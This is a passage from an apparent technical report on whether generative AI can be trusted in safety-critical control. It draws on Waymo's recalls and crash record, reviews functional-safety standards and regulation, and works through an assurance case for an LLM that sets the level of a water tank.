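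The failures recurred in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision. Around the same time, a car tried to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder.

California then barred Waymo from its freeways, effective 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo also stopped using freeways in other states, and was still working on a remedy when it filed the recall.

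The recall over traffic officers came after a collision. The car had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. In its August account, Waymo had used an officer's hand signals at a crash scene to illustrate why the VLM is crucial. It isn't clear whether the VLM misread the signals or another component lost track of them, but the example shows that a description of what a model can do is weak evidence of how reliably it does it.

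NHTSA is also investigating a crash that may not involve a defect. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) examines whether the car was cautious enough, given the time and place. NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is investigating the probable cause.

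A filter that checks only visible hazards might not help in such a case. At the braking rate used above, a car needs about 10 metres to stop from 25 mph but less than 4 metres from 15 mph. Both speeds look safe until the child appears. Physics alone doesn't determine how much a car should slow down for a child who might be there, so the designer has to decide.

### Model, checker or rules

None of the recall reports mentions the validation layer. If the layer checks every trajectory, as Waymo says it does, it passed the ones that took cars into closed lanes in the autumn of 2026. It may have failed to recognise the closures, or it may have had no rule against entering them. Or it may have rated the alternative as more dangerous, since a sudden stop on a freeway can cause a crash. Each explanation would need a different remedy, and outsiders can't tell which is right.

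Most of the known faults were in how the car weighed competing priorities. It put too much weight on clearing the way in the school-bus case, and too much on avoiding other hazards in the construction zones. A range check on a water tank doesn't have this problem because it enforces only one limit. Controlling a car or a power grid means balancing several dangers. In a grid, for example, disconnecting a line may protect it but overload neighbouring lines. A barrier function or trajectory checker enforces only the priorities it was given or learned.

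Seven cars entered the construction lanes on the same day, and three more made a similar mistake on 9 November, so the faults don't resemble the randomness that worries the ISA suppliers. Sampling another trajectory from the model would have helped only if most of its proposals had been safe. A majority vote among several copies of the software would probably have failed too.

The crash record can't show how much the validation layer contributes either. The low rate could come from a good generative model, a good checker, good sensors or careful limits on where the cars drive. An experiment could compare trajectories before and after checking, and count how many of the rejected ones would have led to a crash in simulation. Without such figures, the record supports Waymo's complete system but is weak evidence for a generative model with a different checker.

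### One network from camera to steering

Some of Waymo's competitors rely more on a single network. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of "end-to-end" systems, which take in raw sensor data and directly output steering commands. The companies say these systems are capable of humanlike reasoning. If they are right, more data and better models could let newer companies catch up without Waymo's 15 years of work.

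Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they couldn't meet its safety standard at scale. "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate," he said. Waymo's system also keeps an explicit list of objects and road features that its checker can inspect. If a network goes straight from pixels to steering, a checker has to identify those objects and features independently.

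Thirumalai gave Axios no figures for the end-to-end systems that Waymo tried. Axios notes that Waymo would benefit if regulators adopted its standards, since its competitors would then need years of similar testing. Tesla also differs from Waymo in using only cameras, so a difference in crash rates might come from the sensors rather than the network.

The designs are also more alike than the argument makes them seem. Waymo lets training signals pass through its model from end to end. It has replaced many specialised programs with fewer, larger models, because the programs became impossible to maintain and relied on "brittle human priors". Supporters of end-to-end driving could cite the school-bus recall as an example of this brittleness, since a hand-written rule reacted badly to a prediction that was better, or at least different. A supporter of Waymo could reply that engineers found the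 cause within weeks because the rule and the prediction were separate.

The crash record can't settle this dispute without comparable data for both designs. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers every company that reports crashes to NHTSA, but it compares only the mix of crash types and gives no rates. A company with ten crashes in 1 million miles would look the same as one with ten in 100 million and the same mix of crash types. Evaluating an end-to-end system would require mileage for that system without a human supervisor, since supervised miles would show how well the person and the system drive together. It would also require a human benchmark for the same roads.

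A car maker could also run a conventional safety system beside a generative driver. The safety system could use radar to measure the distance to the vehicle ahead and brake if the gap became too small, whatever the generative model's output. This design would be much closer to Simplex than an AI-based checker is, and engineers could analyse most of it.

Automatic emergency braking suggests how much such a system could achieve. According to Waymo's safety page, it prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, and these are only about a quarter of all crashes. It therefore prevents about one crash in eight. Those figures come from cars with human drivers, but a simple system beside a generative driver would be similarly limited, since it could stop the car from hitting a wall and still let it pass a stopped school bus.

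### From roads to grids and reactors

A car can usually reach a safe state within seconds by stopping. Stopping carries some risk, as the front-to-rear crashes and the freeway cases suggest, but it is an option on most city streets. A power grid has no equivalent, because disconnecting a city cuts power to its hospitals and water pumps, and restoring it can take hours. A reactor can shut down quickly, but its fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling for a long time afterwards. The water tank is between the car and the grid, because closing the inlet is safe only until the water runs out.

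Waymo can also refuse work, and it responded to floods and closed lanes by restricting its service, first on roads that might flood and then on all freeways. Its passengers could take another taxi, but a grid operator has to keep supplying power through a storm, when conditions may be least like those in a generative controller's training data. The operator could switch to a fallback controller for the storm, but only if it had kept that system ready and its staff in practice.

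Cars often have minor incidents that do little harm but give engineers something to investigate. Of the collisions that Waymo has to report, 41% changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph. Plants have similar incidents in ordinary control, such as a tank level that drifts too far from its set point. They have few in protection, because events that require an automatic shutdown are so rare that an operator would learn very little from watching a generative model handle them.

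The recalls also show the difference between a failure rate per mile and a failure rate per demand. The fleet drives millions of miles each week, so eleven incidents in closed lanes are few per mile. But a safety function needs a low failure rate per demand, which here depends on how many closed lanes the cars encountered. Eleven failures in 1,100 closed lanes would be one in 100, right at the limit for SIL 2, while eleven in 110 would be one in ten, too many even for SIL 1. Rivers gives the number of incidents but not how many closures the cars handled correctly.

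For continuous control, the record is better. At an assumed average of 20 mph, 271.3 million miles take about 13.6 million hours. Three serious crashes in that time put the 95% upper bound on the serious-crash rate at about one per 1.75 million hours, which would be good enough for SIL 2 but not for SIL 3. The comparison is rough, because a SIL limits the rate of dangerous failures of a particular function, and many crashes are someone else's fault. But it shows that a system can be far safer than human drivers and still fall short of what engineers expect from the best protection equipment.

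Waymo accumulated those hours by running thousands of nearly identical cars. Power stations differ in their pumps, pipes, sensors and procedures, so a year of operating one is weaker evidence of how a system would perform at another. A manufacturer that sold the same small water-treatment unit to 5,000 towns could more easily copy Waymo's method than the owner of a single reactor could.

Shared software can make many vehicles repeat the same mistake, and this drawback matters more on a power grid. When seven cars make the same mistake on the same day, they create seven separate dangers. If seven substations did so at once, each might push its load onto the others and cause a blackout that no single error could have caused. A grid would therefore need limits on how many sites could run the same version of a model, or protection at each site that didn't depend on the model.

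The evidence from driving is most relevant to slow, repetitive control in many similar installations, where mistakes are visible, small and reversible. An operator of such installations could begin with a few units, count every time one left its operating limits, and expand only as the record grew. Waymo has shown that a generative model can control a vehicle more safely than human drivers under those conditions, with good sensors and a separate check. Its cars have had repeated trouble with school buses and closed lanes, which is a reason not to give a similar model sole responsibility for handling a rare event.

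## What standards and certifiers would accept as evidence

Waymo could build its record on public roads because US federal law lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles and recall them if something goes wrong. Suppliers of safety equipment for aircraft, reactors and many process plants have to convince an assessor before anyone relies on it. Few of the rules assessors apply mention generative models. The rules are much more likely to restrict a model that keeps learning after installation, because its behaviour drifts from what engineers tested.

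### Functional safety standards

The current edition of IEC 61508, the general standard that defines the SIL grades, dates from 2010. It mentions AI as a way to correct faults in a running system, and marks the technique "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. A developer may still use the technique after justifying it and agreeing the reasons with the assessor, but they would have little to base an agreement on because the edition has no methods designed for trained models.

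The main attempt to fill this gap is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that India adopted unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It sorts AI into three classes by how well engineers can assure its safety. Existing safety standards are enough for class I, while class II needs extra methods that engineers can identify. For class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. The report also sorts AI by its role, as these water tank examples show.

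| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and can make automatic decisions | A model replaces the high-level switch |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, but makes no automatic decisions | A model looks for faults in the switch |
| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system | An LLM writes the code for the trip |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A model chooses set points that make the trip act more often |
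| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model summarises shift notes on a separate computer |

TR 5469 accepts Class III technology and models that learn during operation only at level D. It has no separate rule for generative models. It also notes that AI can seem probabilistic even when its algorithm is deterministic, which gives little support to the ISA suppliers' distinction between probabilistic and deterministic AI.

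According to the report, deep-learning models are likely to fall into class II or III. A large LLM is hard to place in class II, because engineers have no specification of the right answer to every input and no accepted way to compensate for the lack of one. Its developers would then have to either reach level D or show that extra methods are sufficient for that particular use. Reaching level D would mean changing the plant so that separation and limits on the model's behaviour prevent it from affecting the safety function.

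TR 5469 reviews the techniques in IEC 61508 and finds that many still work for AI, including fault detection, black-box testing and control of software versions. Others work only in part. Engineers can formally verify parts of an AI application but rarely all of it, because there is too much code. It can also be difficult to trace a model's behaviour back to a requirement such as "detect every pedestrian", because someone has to list everything that counts as a pedestrian, including a person in a wheelchair.

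Statistical test results can also count as evidence, but if the tests use a simulator, engineers have to show that it suits the purpose, can reveal the relevant faults, contains no serious programming errors and matches measurements from the real system. The reactor and building experiments would not meet the last requirement, since neither compared its simulator with the real system it was meant to represent.

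The third edition of IEC 61508 will use these classes. BSI, the British standards body, put out a draft for comment, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. The draft applies the standard to class I software and, together with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to class II. It mentions class III only to state that a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs it. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's notice of the same title (2026). The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*.

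TS 22440 is meant to turn the technical report's advice into requirements. BSI says it covers all types of AI unless it states otherwise, so it doesn't exclude generative models. TS 22440 may not be ready when the new edition of IEC 61508 appears. The part containing worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026. An assessor could then have a standard that allows class II AI, but not all the guidance on how to judge it.

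Until then, a developer can argue from first principles. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, says that UK regulators allow this where no recognised standard applies. It proposes ten "pillars" for the argument, including data, security, human factors and maintenance. It also warns that following its advice may not be enough to comply with the law.

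### Road vehicles and aircraft

Car makers have a more specific document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which ISO published at the end of 2024. According to its abstract, the document covers the whole life of an AI system and calls for evidence on safety requirements, data, architecture and testing to support an assurance argument. The abstract refers to AI in general and neither includes nor excludes generative models by name. The vocabulary still seems unsettled, since ISO's *New work items* (2026) lists a proposal for a separate part on definitions and concepts.

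Aviation authorities have been more restrictive about learning. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for machine learning that assists or works with a crew. It covers models trained before installation but excludes those that learn in flight, and LLMs were outside its main scope. EASA expects a defined operating domain and "learning assurance", meaning evidence on the data, the training process and the finished model. In November 2025 it proposed more formal specifications based on this work.

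In its 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) similarly distinguished "learned" AI, which stays fixed, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It planned to start with fixed models in lower-risk uses. SAE and EUROCAE, the industry's standards bodies, have been drafting a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, that also starts with models trained offline. None of this would prevent a fixed generative model from being used on aircraft, but its developer would have to propose most of the methods for assuring it.

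### Nuclear licensing and the NEA exercise

American nuclear rules don't exclude generative models or set a special test for them. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff reviewed the agency's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and concluded in October 2024 that the framework could generally accommodate AI, though some areas might need clarification. An applicant can therefore ask for approval, but the finding doesn't establish what evidence would be sufficient.

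In a 2024 paper, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest how an applicant might begin. For an AI system that helps reactor operators make decisions, the applicant would collect the existing standards on control rooms and safety software, identify where they don't fit, and add safeguards for the remaining risk. The regulators define AI to include models that continue to evolve, and mention keeping them within a change process agreed in advance. Approval by one of the three regulators wouldn't bind the others.

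The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body within the OECD, has tried out this kind of review. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes two workshops where regulators, plant operators and technologists worked through a mock safety and security case for an AI system that looks for anomalies in live reactor data.

The participants were stricter about using AI to justify running a reactor closer to its operating limits. They wanted diverse and redundant barriers, and suggested checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model, or using AI only to supplement a conventional analysis. They concluded that explaining the AI's output wouldn't be enough on its own for uses with serious consequences.

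This is useful evidence of what would persuade a mixed group of specialists, but it doesn't bind any regulator. The example was an anomaly detector, whose output people can compare with other readings, so it doesn't show how the group would have judged a model that moved control rods.

### European law

The EU AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An LLM that replaced the tank's trip would clearly qualify. It is less clear whether one that adjusts the set point would. The Act's definition includes components whose failure endangers people or property, but its recitals describe safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it directly and aren't needed for it to function.

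Suppliers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documents and logs, and show suitable accuracy and robustness. They also have to enable human oversight, which includes making overseers aware of automation bias. In the cell-image experiment, such a warning barely reduced people's errors, so an assessor should want evidence that the overseers catch mistakes.

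The EU AI Act doesn't exclude generative or continually learning models. A system can keep learning without a new assessment if its supplier specified the changes beforehand and the first assessment covered them. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is stricter and would bar such a model from any use that could affect a safety function.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, its requirements would apply to high-risk infrastructure systems from 2 August 2026 and to safety components of products such as machinery from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Suppliers should check the amended text before relying on the original dates.

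From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. Machines with such behaviour must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. It is debatable whether a model that learned from data but no longer changes counts as self-evolving. A supplier may therefore avoid this assessment by freezing an LLM, even though freezing does not make the model more accurate.

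### An assurance case for the set point

An assurance case begins with one claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. Suppose an LLM proposes a set point for the water tank every 15 minutes. A separate checker limits the proposal, the simple level controller moves the valve, and the independent trip shuts the inlet at 4.5 metres. The top claim could be:

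*While the LLM adjusts the set point, the tank overflows less than once in 10 million hours, and after a surge in demand to 70 litres a second the operators have at least 20 minutes to bring in a second supply.*

The engineers first need limits for the checker. The earlier proof showed that a range of 2 to 4 metres was safe if the town draws 20 litres a second, but at night it might draw only 10. The valve then has to settle at 20% open, and the controller's rule gives that opening only when the water is half a metre above the set point. With a set point of 4 metres, the level would rise slowly towards the trip at 4.5 metres, even though the model's proposal had passed the check and nothing was broken.

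At a demand of 30 litres a second, the water settles half a metre below the set point. In the surge, demand exceeds the inlet's full flow by 20 litres a second, so the level falls 12 centimetres a minute once the operators have fully opened the inlet. A 20-minute reserve therefore requires at least 2.4 metres of water.

Suppose the engineers also want the level to stay at or below 4 metres in normal operation. If demand is between 10 and 30 litres a second, the limits for the set point are:

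lowest set point = 2.4 + 0.5 = 2.9 metres

highest set point = 4.0 − 0.5 = 3.5 metres

By the same reasoning as in the earlier proof, any sequence of set points between these limits keeps the water level between 2.4 and 4 metres, as long as it starts there and the equipment works.

The LLM now has a range of only 60 centimetres. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can leave an AI controller doing little more than following the limiter. To give the model more freedom, engineers could make the limits depend on measured demand or improve the level controller so that the water settles at the set point, but either change would need a new proof.

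For overflows, the case then depends on ordinary equipment. If a level sensor sticks or a valve jams open, the trip has to act. As calculated earlier, overflows stay below one in 10 million hours if such faults occur less than once in 10,000 hours and the trip fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The LLM's hallucination rate doesn't appear in this calculation, because the trip has to cope with those faults whatever the set point is.

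By raising the set point, the model can still shorten the time available to respond to a sensor fault. If the level reading sticks at 2.5 metres, the water takes about 33 minutes to rise from there to the trip level with a set point of 3 metres, but only about 17 with a set point of 3.5 metres. The trip must therefore act fast enough for the worst flow, and the operators can't count on having half an hour to notice the fault.

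| Claim | Evidence | Can existing methods support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating envelope: the LLM has authority only while demand is 10–30 litres a second and the level is 2.4–4 metres | Flow and level records, and a tested rule that detects when either leaves its range | Yes for measured limits, but not for a condition that no sensor shows |
| Checker: only set points of 2.9–3.5 metres reach the controller | A proof of the checker's code, and tests with missing, malformed and extreme values | Yes |
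| Fallback: without the LLM, the controller returns to a set point of 3 metres | Analysis of the controller, its operating record and tests of the handover | Yes |
| Independence: no single fault defeats both the level control and the trip, and the LLM cannot change the checker | Separate sensor, logic and valve, a review of wiring and network access, and regular tests | Largely, though maintenance can undo it |
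| Timing: a late answer never leaves the valve without a controller | A timer that cancels a set point after 30 minutes, and a measured closing time for the trip | Yes |
| Model changes: a new version cannot go beyond the limits of the old one | A frozen configuration, and a review of every change to the model, its inputs or its permissions | Yes for the limits, but not for how well the new version performs |
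| Monitoring: staff learn when an assumption in the case has failed | Logs of proposals, rejections, sensor disagreements and trips | Partly, because rare faults may not appear for years |

The claim about model changes is easier to support than the testing statistics might suggest, because the proof of the level limits doesn't depend on a particular version of the LLM. The proof would remain valid if a supplier replaced the LLM every three months, but not if an update also let the LLM alter the controller's gain. An assessor should therefore be more concerned about a small change to the model's permissions than about a large change to its weights.

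Monitoring after installation can test the case's numbers. If dangerous rises in level occur once in 10,000 hours, the chance of two or more in the first 1,000 hours is only about 0.5%. The plant could agree in advance to withdraw the LLM and investigate if two occurred in that time. This rule is more useful than a promise to "review performance" because staff would know what evidence counts against the case.

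Existing methods can't show that the LLM will choose good set points in untested situations. The case avoids relying on that claim by ensuring that every set point within the limits is acceptably safe. The owner still needs a trial to show that the model saves energy or water compared with a fixed set point of 3 metres. If it saves neither, the plant has gained no benefit from taking on extra software, maintenance and ways for an attacker to get in.

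The argument also fails if the engineers have missed a hazard. For example, the LLM could alternate between 2.9 and 3.5 metres, and every proposal would pass. Each change would move the valve by 24 percentage points, which could wear it out or cause pressure surges in the pipes. A limit on how fast the set point may change would prevent this, but the engineers would have to foresee the problem to include one.

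### A forecast and a trip

If the model only forecasts demand and a conventional scheduler chooses the set point, the engineers can keep most of the same safety case. The checker applies the same limits to the scheduler, and the model needs no way to send commands to the plant. As long as the safety case allows for the worst possible forecast, the engineers don't have to show how often the model is wrong.

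The owner needs more evidence if they use the forecast to justify a smaller reserve. Suppose the scheduler lets the level fall to 1.5 metres whenever the model predicts no surge. A missed surge would then leave the operators only 12.5 minutes, so the case would have to include a claim about how often the model misses one. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one surge in 20, the engineers would need about 60 surges without a miss. At five surges a year, that takes 12 years of records.

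The town may already have those records, and the engineers could run the model on all of them in a day. They would have to exclude any records the model had seen in training and consider whether the town's habits had changed. This is still a realistic amount of evidence. It is more evidence about the model than the set-point case requires, even though a forecast affects the valve less directly, because the forecast now determines how much protection the plant keeps.

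Replacing the trip with the model would require far more evidence. The model would be at usage level A1, and the top claim would be that it fails to shut the inlet on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. Testing alone would take the 3,000 failure-free overfillings calculated earlier, for each version of the model. Most would have to be run in a simulator, which would need its own evidence.

A checker can't reduce this burden as it does for the set point. To correct the model when it wrongly leaves the inlet open, the checker would have to detect that the water is too high and shut the valve. A device that can do that reliably is already a trip, and the plant could use it without the model. Existing methods can support the claims about timing, wiring and frozen software, but not the main claim, which is about an LLM's decisions.

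The model could instead work alongside the existing switch, with either able to shut the inlet. It might detect a developing fault before the water reached 4.5 metres, and the switch would still act if the model missed it. The engineers would have to show that the model doesn't shut the inlet too often, since each false alarm cuts off the tank's supply. Before connecting the model to the valve, they could measure this within months in ordinary operation by recording when it would have shut the inlet.

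### Whether an assurance case proves anything

An assurance case can be persuasive but wrong. The people who write one usually want the system approved, so they look for supporting evidence and may stop when the document seems complete. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that caused the fire and had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

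An LLM can make this problem worse by producing a fluent explanation for a bad set point. Alexander warned about safety documents drafted by LLMs, but also calls the validity of some ordinary safety documents "deeply questionable", giving the overall probability on a fault tree as an example.

But a case can expose its assumptions to people who want to find fault with it. The tank's range of 2 to 4 metres looked safe until the engineers had to justify the claim about the operating envelope and asked what happens at night. A second engineer could check that calculation in minutes and look for another demand pattern that breaks the new limits. If approval were based on the LLM's average accuracy, a critic would have much less to check.

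The person who judges the case should not benefit from its approval. IEC says the third edition of IEC 61508 will introduce independence requirements for people who carry out safety assurance. Independence helps most when the assessor can run new tests, not just read the case. At Buncefield, an assessor could have approved a correct diagram of the high-level switch while the installed switch was missing its padlock.

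Some claims will still rest on judgement, including the claim that the engineers have found all the serious hazards. An assessor can accept that judgement when the model can only move the set point within a 60-centimetre range and a tested trip backs it up. If the model replaces the trip, a single missed hazard could overflow the tank.
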